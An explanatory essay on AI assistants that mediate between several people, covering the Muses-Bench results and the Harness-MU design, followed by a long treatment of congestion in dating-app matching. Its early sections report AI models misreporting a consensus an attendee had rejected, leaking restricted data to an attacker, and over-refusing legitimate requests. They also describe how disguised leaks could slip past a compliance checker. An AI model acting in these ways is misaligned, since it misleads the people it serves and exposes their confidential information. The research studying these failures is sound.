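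Scheduling was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 did best, with a success rate of 80.1%. Its rate was 85.2% when people gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for some of it. Weaker models sometimes reported agreement when there was none. In one transcript, an attendee rejected 10:30 on Wednesday because of critical maintenance, but Llama 3 70B still announced a consensus on that time.

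Scheduling with many constraints is difficult even for one user, so the researchers ran a control with the same calendars but a single organiser speaking for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for the four models tested. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of separate people, and less from the scheduling itself.

A similar control for restricted data gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points over the conversation when other users were present, and by 6.6 points when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked data in 32% of conversations when alone with the attacker and in none when legitimate users were present. All four models served authorised users better one at a time. Adding people to a conversation seems to make models more cautious with everyone, which protects some secrets but also blocks some legitimate requests.

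### What the scores leave open

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in the data and scheduling tasks. When the researchers replaced it with the weaker GPT-4o mini, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the exact rates depend as much on the simulated colleagues as on the assistant. Human raters found most of a sample of 60 cases plausible, but real colleagues forget things, hint, and change their minds.

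The researchers also fixed everyone's authority and access in advance. Muses-Bench therefore measures whether a model obeys the rules it is given, and a model could score 100 while enforcing a rule that none of the people affected would accept. Yang and colleagues say that their hierarchy isn't a recommendation, and that an assistant that simply follows seniority could entrench existing imbalances of power.

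One of their tests suggests this could happen by accident. They gave the most authority to the people with the most junior titles, and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, apparently because it still gave some weight to titles. If a team puts an intern in charge of its event, an assistant that does this might still defer to the manager.

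The models in the table are no longer the newest. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and a plan to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chats on 23 December. Newer models may well schedule better, since OpenAI's success rate rose from 53.5% with GPT-5.1 to 68.5% with GPT-5.6-Sol. There is less reason to expect over-refusal to decline, since utility on restricted data stayed between 57.9 and 61.2 across the four OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6-Sol.

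### Enforcing the rules outside the model

If the list of authorised people exists before the conversation starts, the model doesn't need to work out who is on it. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, take this approach. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. Theirs has four parts:

1. The Gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up each person's authority and the restricted items they may see.
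2. A planning step uses a language model to write a short instruction for each person's reply, such as to grant the request, or to refuse it and offer other help.
3. Separate model calls, called Workers, write the replies. Each one addresses one person and doesn't see the others' conversations, so Omar can't slip an instruction into the reply that Dana gets.
4. The ComplianceChecker, also ordinary code, searches each reply for restricted text. If it finds some that the recipient may not see, it substitutes a fixed refusal.

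Fan and colleagues tested the harness on the first two tasks of Muses-Bench with four models, including small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano. Privacy reached 100% with all four. Utility rose from 59.7% to 98.9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 25.7% to 58.9% with GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy at carrying out instructions rose from 42.2% to 91.2% when the instructions were compatible, and from 30.9% to 78.1% when they conflicted.

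The perfect privacy score was almost guaranteed, because the benchmark counts a leak when a reply contains a restricted string of text, and the ComplianceChecker removes replies that contain one. Both would miss a reply that gave a secret figure as "a bit under two million", and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks can evade their checker. The privacy scores before the final check, 93.2% with DeepSeek and 99.8% with Qwen, are a better guide to the rest of the design.

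The gains in following instructions are better supported. The harness runs the benchmark's own checks and asks for a revision when a reply fails, but this accounts for only 7.9 of the 49 points GPT-4.1 nano gained on compatible instructions. Most of the improvement came from planning and separating the replies. The harness uses about five times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that developers usually pay for. With DeepSeek, waiting time fell from 148 to 131 seconds per scenario because the Workers run in parallel.

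Refusals can also leak information. The harness forbids its planner to write that only a certain person has access, since this reveals who does. It also treats mentioning the list of authorised users as an error. The ComplianceChecker's fixed refusal breaks that rule by telling the person that they don't appear to be on the list.

Everyone in a group chat reads the same message, so the assistant can include only what every reader is allowed to know. If Ana may see the budget and the guest list, and Ben may see the guest list and the address, a message to both can mention only the guest list. Each new member can further limit what the assistant may say, so it has to check again whenever someone joins.

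### What the developers' rules provide

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of principal for Claude: the company itself, operators and end users. Its constitution also allows for several users at once. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them and can give each authority over different matters, such as a project's design or its resources. This is more flexible than ranking everyone by seniority, but it relies on the operator knowing the group, and the company that makes a chat app doesn't know who is in charge of a book club that uses it.

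OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order introduced in September 2025 as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root contains rules that nothing in a conversation can override, and guidelines are defaults that users can change. All users share one level, so the order doesn't rank Dana against Omar.

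According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the spec let later instructions override earlier ones at the same level of authority. This works when one person changes their mind, but in the book club it would let whoever wrote last decide about Omar.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports an updated chain of command and new guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

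OpenAI had to handle these questions in ChatGPT's group chats, a feature it has since withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join group chats from 9 July 2026, and existing ones were to become read-only. While the feature ran, ChatGPT did not use its personal memory of any member in a group chat, and it formed no new memories there. This protection was blunt but strong, because ChatGPT couldn't reveal private memories it had no access to in the group. It also meant that someone who had told ChatGPT about an allergy in private had to mention it again in the group.

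The protection covered memory but not everything a person had typed. When a user added someone to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copied that conversation into the new group chat, and anyone in the group could share the invitation link. A user who had complained about Omar earlier in that conversation would have needed to start a new one to keep the group from reading the complaint.

OpenAI let ChatGPT judge when to speak, though members could also call on it by name. Each response counted toward the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, so the product still treated every reply as addressed to one person. But if one member was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone in the chat.

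### A secret that someone else needs

Access lists work best when the people who need information are the people allowed to have it. Suppose Ana and Ben are about to rent a flat together for a year. Ben has privately told their shared assistant that he has applied for a job abroad, will hear back in three weeks, and thinks he has a 40% chance of getting it. Ana, who doesn't know this, asks the assistant whether there is any reason not to sign the lease today.

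If Ben leaves, Ana will lose £6,000 in rent she can't share, so signing today costs her £2,400 on average. Waiting three weeks would cost her £300, so telling her is worth about £2,100 to her. Suppose Ben would pay £1,000 to keep the secret, because his current employer might hear of it. If confidentiality is part of Ben's utility, telling Ana gives the higher total. If it belongs to Π, telling her is ruled out, however much she would lose.

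The best argument for the hard limit is that Ben would not have confided in an assistant that reveals secrets whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms. Ana would then be no better informed, and the assistant would have no chance to persuade him to tell her. The argument against it is that Ana relies on the assistant too. If she later learns that it helped her fill in the lease while keeping the job secret from her, she will have good reason to feel betrayed.

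The assistant can keep the secret without lying. It can't tell Ana that there is no reason to wait, because that would be a lie. Declining to answer is safer, but only if the assistant would also decline when it had nothing to hide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flatmate has told the assistant something important, and that it always declines in those cases but declines in only 5% of the others. It declines 14.5% of the time, and real secrets account for 10 of those 14.5 percentage points. Ana can therefore infer from a refusal that there is a 69% chance of something she should know. If the assistant declines every time, she learns nothing from a refusal.

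The assistant could therefore tell everyone that it doesn't reveal or vouch for what others have told it in private. It could also tell everyone that people who sign a lease together should ask each other about their plans and look for a clause that lets one of them leave early. This is good advice for any flatmates, but it stops being neutral if the assistant presses it harder with Ana than with anyone else.

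It can be more direct with Ben. It can tell him that Ana is deciding today and that it won't assure her that nothing is wrong, then ask him to speak to her or let it do so. It can also point out that Ana only needs to know that he might move out, which he may be willing to tell her without mentioning the employer or even the job.

A harness alone would not solve this problem. A Worker that had never seen Ben's message could truthfully tell Ana that it knew of no reason to wait, but Ana would think she was hearing from the assistant Ben had confided in. Muses-Bench would also miss the problem, because it counts Ana as an unauthorised user. It would give the assistant full marks for privacy, and neither of its scores would reflect her £6,000.

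If Ben still refuses and Ana signs, keeping his secret harms her. A group might reasonably want exceptions, for instance when someone is in physical danger, and some might include large financial losses. But Ben has to know about any exception before he confides in the assistant, because he can't take back what he has told it.

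## Introducing people without overloading the popular

Dana and Omar already knew each other when their book club's assistant had to choose between them. A mediator that introduces strangers acts earlier and affects which relationships can start. Dating apps, job boards and mentoring schemes do this through reciprocal recommendation, which recommends people to each other and succeeds only when both sides are interested.

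A music service can recommend the same song to a million listeners because any number of people can play it. If a dating app recommends one woman to a thousand men, she can't reply to most of them, and they have given their attention to someone who may never see their profiles. Congestion occurs when a few people get more attention than they can respond to while others get little.

An app that chooses recommendations for each user separately tends to overload popular users. Suppose the app shows every man the woman with whom he has the best chance. Some women appeal to almost everyone, log in daily and often return interest, so they rank first for many men. Each prediction may be accurate on its own, but it doesn't account for all the other men getting the same recommendation.

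### Sixty likes before the first login

*Costs and Benefits of Congestion in Two-Sided Markets* (Lehmann, Terrier and Lalive, 2023) studied 8,788 men and 4,238 women who joined a dating app similar to Tinder in 2014 and 2015. A moderator checked each new profile and put it online, often hours before the user returned to browse. When they first logged in, women had an average of 61.5 likes waiting, and men had 3.0. There were twice as many men as women, and men liked 53% of the profiles they saw, while women liked 11%.

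A woman with many likes may differ from other women in ways that also affect how she responds, so the researchers used the number of men on the app in the 24 hours after she created her profile. That number affects how many likes she gets but should have little to do with her looks or tastes. They estimated that 100 extra likes for a woman cut a given admirer's chance of ever appearing on her screen by 23 percentage points, or nearly half. His chance of a match also fell by nearly half, and matches took about two days longer.

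Women hardly became choosier when they had more likes, so men lost out mainly because the women never saw them. This is an externality in the sense used earlier. On average, a man who liked a woman had 113 rivals, and each further like she received lowered each rival's chance of being seen by about 0.23 percentage points. Four further likes therefore meant about one fewer viewing across all the rivals.

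Congestion can occur even when people's tastes differ. *Managing Congestion in Two-Sided Platforms* (Calsamiglia, Doval and colleagues, 2023) examined a site for renting rooms in Barcelona. The site ranked rooms by criteria such as how recent the listing was, and broke ties using a random order that was the same for every renter. Renters clicked mostly on the rooms they saw first, and 80% of rooms never received a request. But renters who clicked on a room were about as likely to request it when it was ranked twentieth as when it was ranked first, so many of the ignored rooms were probably as good as the popular ones.

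Breaking ties differently for each renter would spread the requests with almost no downside. In the researchers' simulations, personalising the rankings raised the value of the rooms people found, but also increased congestion because renters' tastes overlapped.

### Deferred acceptance

Economists have long studied how to allocate places that many people want. Their best-known procedure is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose a mentoring scheme has three students and three mentors, and each mentor can take one student. Ines and Jack both rank the mentors in the order Ruth, Samir, Tess, while Kofi ranks Samir first, then Ruth, then Tess. Ruth ranks Jack first, then Kofi, then Ines. Samir ranks Ines first, then Kofi, then Jack. Tess would take anyone.

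1. Each student proposes to their favourite mentor. Ruth hears from Ines and Jack, keeps Jack for now and rejects Ines. Samir keeps Kofi for now.
2. Ines proposes to her next choice, Samir. He prefers her to Kofi, so he keeps her and releases Kofi.
3. Kofi proposes to Ruth, who prefers Jack and rejects him.
4. Kofi proposes to Tess, who accepts. No student has another proposal to make, so all the provisional acceptances become final.

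The result pairs Jack with Ruth, Ines with Samir and Kofi with Tess. It is stable, meaning that no student and mentor would both leave their partners for each other, and nobody would rather be alone. Kofi would prefer Samir or Ruth, but neither would leave their current student for him. Stability matters in a scheme that people can leave, because a student and mentor who preferred each other to their partners could pair up on their own.

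A stable matching can still favour one side over the other. Suppose there are only two students, Ines and Jack, and two mentors, Ruth and Samir. Ines prefers Ruth and Jack prefers Samir, but Ruth prefers Jack and Samir prefers Ines. If the students propose, both get their first choices and both mentors get their second. If the mentors propose, the reverse happens. Both results are stable, so whoever designs the scheme decides which side does better.

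A stable matching also doesn't always produce the largest number of successful relationships. Suppose Ines and Ruth have a 30% chance of a lasting mentorship, Ines and Samir 28%, Jack and Ruth 28%, and Jack and Samir only 5%. If everyone prefers the partner they have the best chance with, any stable matching pairs Ines with Ruth. That leaves Jack with Samir, for a total of 0.35 expected lasting mentorships. The other pairing would give 0.56, but it isn't stable because Ines and Ruth would both rather be matched with each other.

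Stable matching can't help people whom nobody has room for. When preferences contain no ties, every stable matching leaves out the same people. When students propose, they can't gain by misreporting their rankings, but mentors sometimes can.

Dating apps face a further difficulty because nobody ranks thousands of strangers. Software has to predict the rankings, and it produces a list of suggestions that people may ignore. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, argue that stability isn't essential for this purpose. For them, deferred acceptance is useful because it limits how many people can crowd around one person.

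### From likes to effective dates

Sekiya and colleagues worked with CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. Men send most of the initial likes, and if a woman returns one, the two can exchange messages. The researchers call this a date, although the pair may never meet.

After the app has recommended a woman to a man, four more things must happen before they have a date. He must log in, he must like her, she must log in, and she must like him back. The dating rate is the product of the four probabilities:

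δ = λ₁ × α × λ₂ × β

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the man's and the woman's chances of logging in, α is the chance that he likes her once he sees her, and β is the chance that she returns the like once she sees it. If these four probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the dating rate is 0.012, or about one date for every 83 recommendations.

Leaving out the woman's half of the product leads to fewer dates. In a simulation with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, based on CoupLink's own predictions, showing men the women they were most likely to like brought each woman an average of 5.4 likes a day, but each man only 0.04 dates. Ranking by the dating rate reduced likes to 3.7 per woman and tripled dates to 0.12 per man.

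That still doesn't deal with congestion, because the dating rate for one pair doesn't account for the woman's other dates. The researchers therefore count effective dates. They assume that a woman with several dates on the same day picks one at random to take further, and only that one counts. A man has a 1/(1 + *X*) chance of being picked if she has dates with *X* other men that day.

To find the average of 1/(1 + *X*), let μ be the number of dates the woman can expect that day. When each single date is unlikely, the number of dates roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. The average then works out as

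(1 − e^(−μ)) / μ

and each expected date is multiplied by this discount. It is close to 1 when μ is small, 0.63 when μ is 1 and 0.32 when μ is 3. Multiplying the discount by μ gives a woman's total of effective dates, 1 − e^(−μ), which is also her chance of having at least one date.

Suppose the app can recommend one woman to each of ten men. Each man has a dating rate of 0.3 with woman A and 0.2 with woman B.

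| Men shown A and B | Expected dates | Effective dates | A's chance of a date | B's chance of a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 95% | 0% |
| 6 and 4 | 2.6 | 1.39 | 83% | 55% |
| 5 and 5 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 78% | 63% |

Showing A to all ten men produces the most dates, because she is every man's best prospect, but the fewest effective ones, because the men are mostly competing for the same evening. The even split produces the highest number of effective dates. The Poisson shortcut is slightly inaccurate at rates this high, and exact calculation gives 0.97 effective dates when all ten see A and 1.50 for the even split. The shortcut is more accurate at real dating rates, which are far lower.

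However, each man's own assistant wouldn't choose the even split. If one man shown B switched to A, his chance of an effective date would rise from 12.6% to 13.9%, but the total would fall from 1.41 to 1.39. Ten loyal assistants that anticipated one another would show A to six men and B to four, since a seventh man would do worse with A than with B. So in this example, most of the damage comes from assistants ignoring how many other men are shown the same person, and only a little from conflicting loyalties.

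### Limiting exposure

Ordinary deferred acceptance can cap how many men on the app are shown each woman. In a simulated market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a cap of 25 produced no more effective dates than no cap, because it prevented too many promising introductions. A cap of 40 produced more effective dates than either.

A cap on the number of men is also crude. Women notice how many likes and dates they get, but they don't see how many men the app has shown them to. Suppose C has a dating rate of 0.02 with every man. A cap of five men would limit her to 0.1 expected dates, far too few to overload her. Sekiya and colleagues therefore propose exposure-constrained deferred acceptance (ECDA), which gives each woman a budget of expected likes or expected dates. With a budget of 1.5 expected dates, the app could show C to 75 men but A to only five.

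The software runs the whole procedure on predictions, before anyone logs in:

1. It takes a man who still has free places on his list and proposes him to the highest-ranked woman who has not yet rejected him.
2. It charges the woman's budget for the likes or dates that he would be expected to bring.
3. It provisionally keeps the men she ranks highest until her budget runs out. If only part of the last man fits, it recommends her to him with a matching probability, such as 40%.
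4. It moves the rejected men on to their next choices, and stops when every list is full or the remaining men have nobody left to try.

This would be slow on a large app, but a faster method works if both sides rank each other by dating rate. The software goes through all possible pairs once, from the highest dating rate to the lowest. For each pair, it sets the probability of a recommendation to the smallest of three numbers: 1, the free places on the man's list, and the woman's remaining budget divided by the amount this man would use. This greedy method gives the same result as the full procedure because a pair's dating rate is the same for both people. When the software reaches a pair, it has already considered everyone either person ranks higher, so it never has to reverse an acceptance.

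In the example with ten men and a budget of 1.5 dates, the method starts with A, whose budget is full after five men at 0.3 dates each. The other five go to B and use 1.0 dates of her budget, which gives the even split.

The next table shows results from the larger simulation, where each man got 65 recommendations. The first two columns of figures are per man per day.

| Method | Dates | Effective dates | Man's chance of a date | Woman's chance of a date |
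|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoupLink's existing system | 0.1182 | 0.0584 | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Deferred acceptance, up to 140 men per woman | 0.1033 | 0.0605 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| ECDA, up to 1.5 expected dates per woman | 0.0928 | 0.0623 | 4.0% | 9.3% |

Compared with the existing system, ECDA produced 7% more effective dates but 21% fewer dates overall, and a man's chance of having any date fell by about a fifth. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much less a match with an overloaded woman is worth than other matches. The researchers use the random pick only as a convenient way to set this discount and don't present it as a description of how people choose.

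The women's higher chance of a date isn't separate evidence for the method. Effective dates and women's chances both depend on how many women have at least one date, so they tend to rise together.

### The CoupLink experiment

CoupLink tested ECDA on real users from 13 to 26 January 2026, with a budget of 1.5 expected dates per woman per day. Users in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, got the new recommendations, while users in Kansai and Tokai, treated as a single control area, kept the old ones. Dividing users within one region would have distorted the comparison, because when some men stop pursuing a popular woman, her other admirers benefit too.

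The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They took the change in Kanto after the switch and subtracted the change in Kansai and Tokai over the same days, which cancels out the effect of a holiday that affects all the regions equally. The design assumes that outcomes in the regions would have changed by the same amount without the new system.

The system did what its designers intended, according to the app's own predictions. Expected dates fell slightly, while effective dates and women's chances of a date rose. The table shows what users did in the two weeks after each recommendation, first for all women and then without the top 0.1% of receiver-days (one receiver-day is one woman on one day). Standard errors are in brackets.

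| Effect of ECDA | All women | Without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per woman | +0.264 (0.059) | +0.334 (0.058) |
| Dates per man | −0.002 (0.002) | +0.003 (0.002) |
| Effective dates per man | +0.002 (0.001) | +0.003 (0.001) |
| Man's chance of a date | −0.001 (0.001) | +0.002 (0.001) |
| Woman's chance of a date | +0.003 (0.002) | +0.005 (0.002) |

With everyone included, women received more likes, but the effect on the chance of a date was near zero and not statistically significant for either sex. It became positive and statistically significant for both only without the top 0.1%, and then only at the lenient 10% level. For women, the estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, a change of about one standard error.

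Sekiya and colleagues also looked at the results without these women because a lost date with one of them may have been worth little. Before the trial, the top 0.1% in Kanto received 4.6% of all recommendations. They returned likes unusually often, but after a mutual like they were only about a third as likely as other women to exchange messages. Leaving out the top 0.5% or 1% gave similar results, and the researchers' main estimates include all of these women.

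But the treatment works by taking recommendations away from these same women. If a policy takes £10 from one person and gives £1 to each of eight others, it loses £2 overall, but it looks like an £8 gain if we leave out the person who lost the £10. The trimmed figures measure only how the remaining 99.9% fared.

Messages give some indication of whether the lost dates mattered. With everyone included, women sent slightly fewer messages and slightly fewer men sent any, though both results are weak. Messaging didn't change in the analysis that excluded the top 0.1%. The system spread likes more widely, but there is no sign that it led to more conversations.

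The trial's public registration, Komatsu's *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026), dates from the day before the launch and doesn't mention excluding anyone. It lists Gini indices, a standard measure of inequality, among the main outcomes for both sexes, but the paper's tables of field results don't include them. The researchers chose the treated area at random, but with only two areas, any local event in Tokyo during those two weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the new system. They call their significance levels suggestive.

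### Two experiments that found more matches

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) report a much larger gain in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*. They worked with an American dating app that shows each user three to nine profiles a day. Their algorithm maximises expected matches and takes account of each user's backlog, meaning the people who have liked the user but whom the user hasn't yet seen. Showing someone from the backlog is efficient because only one more like is needed for a match.

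They also found that people who had recently matched became pickier. Each additional match lowered the chance of liking a new profile by at least 3%, so the algorithm penalizes giving someone many matches at once. In simulations, about four-fifths of the improvement came from finding better pairs and the rest from allowing for this effect.

In August 2020, the app used the algorithm in Houston for a week and kept its old one in Austin and Dallas. Weekly matches rose from 704 to 890 in Houston, fell from 901 to 836 in Austin, and rose from 1,113 to 1,168 in Dallas. Houston gained 186 matches while the other two cities lost an average of 5, so the estimated effect is 191 more matches a week, an increase of at least 27%. An earlier draft by Rios and colleagues reported 40%, but the published version, which adds a second experiment in Austin, gives the lower figure.

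Likes in Houston fell by 9% while matches rose, so fewer likes went unreciprocated. The algorithm was probably not just using up likes that had accumulated under the old system, since 49% of that week's matches came from likes sent within the week, compared with 38% the week before. The app's business rules let the algorithm choose only 38% of the profiles it showed, so a full rollout might do better.

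These results don't contradict CoupLink's, because the two teams counted different things. A popular user's tenth match of the day adds as much to the Houston total as someone else's first, whereas CoupLink's measure gives that tenth match almost no weight. The main Houston figures also don't show how evenly the new matches were spread across users.

Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching*, set out to spread recommendations more evenly and also got more matches. Their method uses something like a price. Their earlier paper, *Prediction and Congestion in Two-Sided Markets* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2019), describes a matching cost that rises as more people compete for someone. Users don't pay this cost, which exists only in the calculation. Suppose a man would value a match with one woman at 10 and with another at 7, but the matching costs are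 6 and 1. Subtracting the costs leaves 4 for the first woman and 6 for the second, so the app recommends the second.

In simulations with data from a Taiwanese dating service, standard methods had coverage below 30%, where coverage is the number of different people recommended divided by the number of recommendations. The versions with a matching cost exceeded 60%. The researchers then tested their approach in a randomised experiment on a dating platform and reported less inequality, better predictions and substantially more couples.

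*Reducing Recommendation Inequality on Online Dating* (NTU Highlights, 2023), a summary of the experiment from the researchers' university, describes one treatment group and two control groups. In the treatment group, recommendations covered more of the women, and there were no longer "superstar" users who appeared on a great many lists. The summary gives the gain in matches as "more than 1.2 times more", which could mean 20% or 120%. The groups also shared one platform, so they could affect each other, a problem that CoupLink's regional design avoids. If treated men stopped contacting the most popular women, men in the control groups would have had fewer rivals, and the comparison would understate the benefit.

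### What the popular person wants

The popular person is also a user, and an even split can leave her worse off. In the ten-man example, it cuts A's expected dates from 3 to 1.5. The effective-date measure shows only a small loss for her because it treats her as picking among her dates at random, and so gaining nothing from having a choice. Someone who chooses carefully may value the second and third dates a good deal.

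Lehmann and colleagues found that extra likes helped some women. For women who looked through profiles quickly, 100 more likes raised by 38 percentage points the share of men on their first screens who had already liked them. Women who spent longer on each profile gained nothing. A policy that discourages men from liking popular women can therefore hurt those who browse quickly, particularly if it discourages men they would have liked back.

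CoupLink gave every woman the same budget. Since women differ so much in how many likes they can use, a mediator could instead estimate each person's budget or ask them what it should be. A mentor might want two enquiries a month and a recruiter two hundred. The procedure already allows this because each person's budget is a separate number.

Some remedies leave the choice with users. *Managing Congestion in a Matching Market via Demand Information Disclosure* reports a randomised experiment on a large dating app in which users saw how much demand a person had recently faced. This could have backfired if users had taken popularity as a sign of quality and pursued popular people even more. The notice worked best with a message explaining how demand affected the person's capacity to respond, and the effects came mainly from men and from users who relied on sending the first message.

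Other methods build fairness into the objective. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, uses Nash products to find recommendations such that almost nobody envies another user's. Operators may not want recommendations to be that fair, since *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* finds that popular users bring in revenue and matches as long as they stay within reach.

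## What introductions do to sorting, inequality and networks

An app that makes millions of introductions influences which users get most of the attention, how often people pair up with someone of a different age or race, and which circles of friends or colleagues have any contact with each other. These patterns can emerge without anyone choosing them, from recommendations that each look reasonable.

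### Why apps favour popular users

In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, Celdir, Cho and Hwang examined a South Korean service that recommended two people a day to each of about 240,000 users. Users rated each other's attractiveness from 1 to 5, and those whose average rating was one point higher received 64% more recommendations. The women the service recommended to men more often were also less likely to accept their messages. Women with above-average ratings accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women.

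This could still be profitable, because the service charged users to open a full profile and to send a message, but not to accept one. In the researchers' model, a man writes to a woman if the value of a match, multiplied by the chance that she accepts, exceeds the fee plus what he could expect without her. A match with a popular woman is worth more to him on average, but she has better alternatives and so is choosier.

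Under one set of values for the model, with no congestion, men write to 25% of the popular women they see, who accept 30% of the messages. They write to 20% of the other women, who accept half. A hundred recommendations of popular women therefore produce 25 messages and 7.5 matches, while a hundred recommendations of other women produce 20 messages and 10 matches. Showing popular women brings in more revenue, but showing the others produces more matches. If popular women were less choosy and accepted 40% of messages, men would write to 35% of them, and showing popular women would increase both revenue and matches.

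The researchers also simulated the service using predictions from its real data, in which 45% of women counted as popular. The table shows what happened when the service recommended women to men.

| What the service maximises | Popular women's share of recommendations | Messages sent | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 69% | 561,462 | 81,295 |
| Matches | 52% | 453,686 | 111,845 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 45% | 242,881 | 35,887 |

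Maximising revenue prevented more than a quarter of the possible matches. When the service recommended men to women, the two goals produced nearly the same results, with popular men getting 68% and 66% of recommendations. Popular men were only a little choosier than other men.

Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), reports that unbiased recommendations tend to reduce both revenue and matches. The research's simulation is weak evidence for this, because its unbiased service picks people at random, ignoring compatibility as well as popularity. A service could give popular and unpopular women equal exposure and still show each man the women most likely to suit him. The simulation didn't include such a service, so we can't tell from it how equal exposure alone would affect revenue or matches.

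An operator's incentives can also change over time. In an extended version of the model, a service that can attract new users through a reputation for good matches makes similar recommendations to one that maximises matches. Once it has little room to grow, it goes back to favouring popular users.

### Who may write first

Some apps restrict what users can do as well as whom they see. Bumble launched in 2015 with a rule that only women could start a conversation in heterosexual matches. Kanoria and Saban, in *Facilitating the Search for Partners on Matching Platforms*, show how such a rule can help the men it restricts.

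In their model, the value of a partner is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from pair to pair, and people learn it only by studying a profile. Suppose twice as many men as women join, the effort of studying a profile counts as a loss of 0.02, and people can stay on the app for a long time. If anyone may write first, men write to every woman they see without studying her profile, because most messages fail, so the effort would usually be wasted. Half of the men find a partner, with an average value of 0.5, so a man can expect 0.25. Women study the messages they get and can expect 0.80.

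If only women may write first, they study profiles before writing, and men find it worthwhile to study the women who write to them. A man's expected payoff rises to 0.31 and a woman's falls to 0.76, because men now turn some women down. The average over all users rises from 0.43 to 0.46.

No man would adopt this restriction alone, because women would have no reason to write to him while other men kept writing to them. When the rule applies to all men, women have to write. Each man who declines a woman also leaves her available to the others, so men benefit when other men are choosy.

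In this example women lose slightly, so the rule doesn't help everyone. Kanoria and Saban find a case where nobody loses, but only when the effort of studying profiles shrinks toward zero. Suppose 100 highly sought-after men, 200 other men and 225 women join an app that shows how sought-after each man is. For one plausible size of the gap between the two groups of men, 125 women hold out for the highly sought-after men. Twenty-five of these women leave without a partner, and only 100 of the other men find one.

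If the app hides the men's popularity and lets only women write first, all 225 women find partners. The expected payoff of the less popular men rises from 0.25 to 0.45, while everyone else's stays the same. Women who held out for a better partner had a chance of finding one, but the risk of ending up alone cancelled out that benefit.

The evidence for such rules is mostly theoretical. Kanoria and Saban cite the odd-job marketplace TaskRabbit, whose 2014 redesign had clients contact workers instead of having workers bid for jobs. Search became easier and matches increased, though other parts of the redesign may have contributed. They also cite an earlier model with the opposite conclusion, that the larger group should propose. In that model the main problem is congestion, where several people pursue the same partner while others get no offers. Kanoria and Saban assume instant replies, which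 rules out congestion. Real apps have both congestion and wasted effort, so the better rule depends on which does more damage.

Some users may willingly accept restrictions. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2018) finds that people with poor alternatives will pay more for a service that limits everyone's choice, because they gain more from reduced competition than they lose from having fewer options. People with good alternatives prefer unlimited choice, so both kinds of service can survive.

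### Pairing with people who are less similar

Sorting is people's tendency to pair up with others like themselves. It can increase inequality, for example when two high earners marry and pass on their advantages to their children. Sorting may reflect what people want, but it may also occur because they avoid approaching someone who seems likely to reject them.

*Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2016 field experiment to separate these explanations. A dating platform randomly divided 100,000 new users into two equal groups. For a month, one group could see whether the person on the screen had already liked them, which was normally a paid feature. The other group had to like someone first to find out. The researchers analysed 15,805 heterosexual users of the mobile app and counted a match when a user started a conversation in which each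 person sent at least two messages.

Men in the treated group started 13% more conversations that became matches with people who had already liked them, and women 28% more. These matches were also less similar in several ways:

- The average age gap was 4.5 years, compared with 4.1 in the control group.
- Sixty-one percent were between people of different races, compared with 57%.
- Differences in education and body type were larger.
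- The difference in desirability, measured by how many people had written to each person before the experiment, was smaller.

The extra messages went mainly to people the user would otherwise have had little chance of matching with. Among men looking at someone who had liked them, the information raised the chance that they wrote to that person from 25% to about 31%. So some people who seem to prefer partners like themselves may just expect people unlike them to turn them down.

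Across all matches, the effect was much smaller. The interracial share rose only from 57.5% to 58.1%, because most matches were with people who hadn't already liked the user, and those matches didn't become more mixed by race. Many users also didn't state their race, and people who exchange four messages may not go on to form a relationship.

Yoo and colleagues then simulated matches without any fear of rejection or effort of writing. The share of interracial matches rose from 43% to 58% when men proposed, but fell from 63% to 55% when women did. Making it easier to approach people can therefore raise or lower the share of interracial matches, depending on which side proposes.

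### A request to filter by race

Suppose a user asks a matchmaker to show only white people. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) argues that racial preferences in dating reflect a history of racism and fetishisation, and that recommendations can change what people want. It is responding to the view that such a preference might be a matter of taste, like a preference for certain musicians. That view is a version of the objection that intimate choices are no business of the platform, which could also be raised against refusing the user's request.

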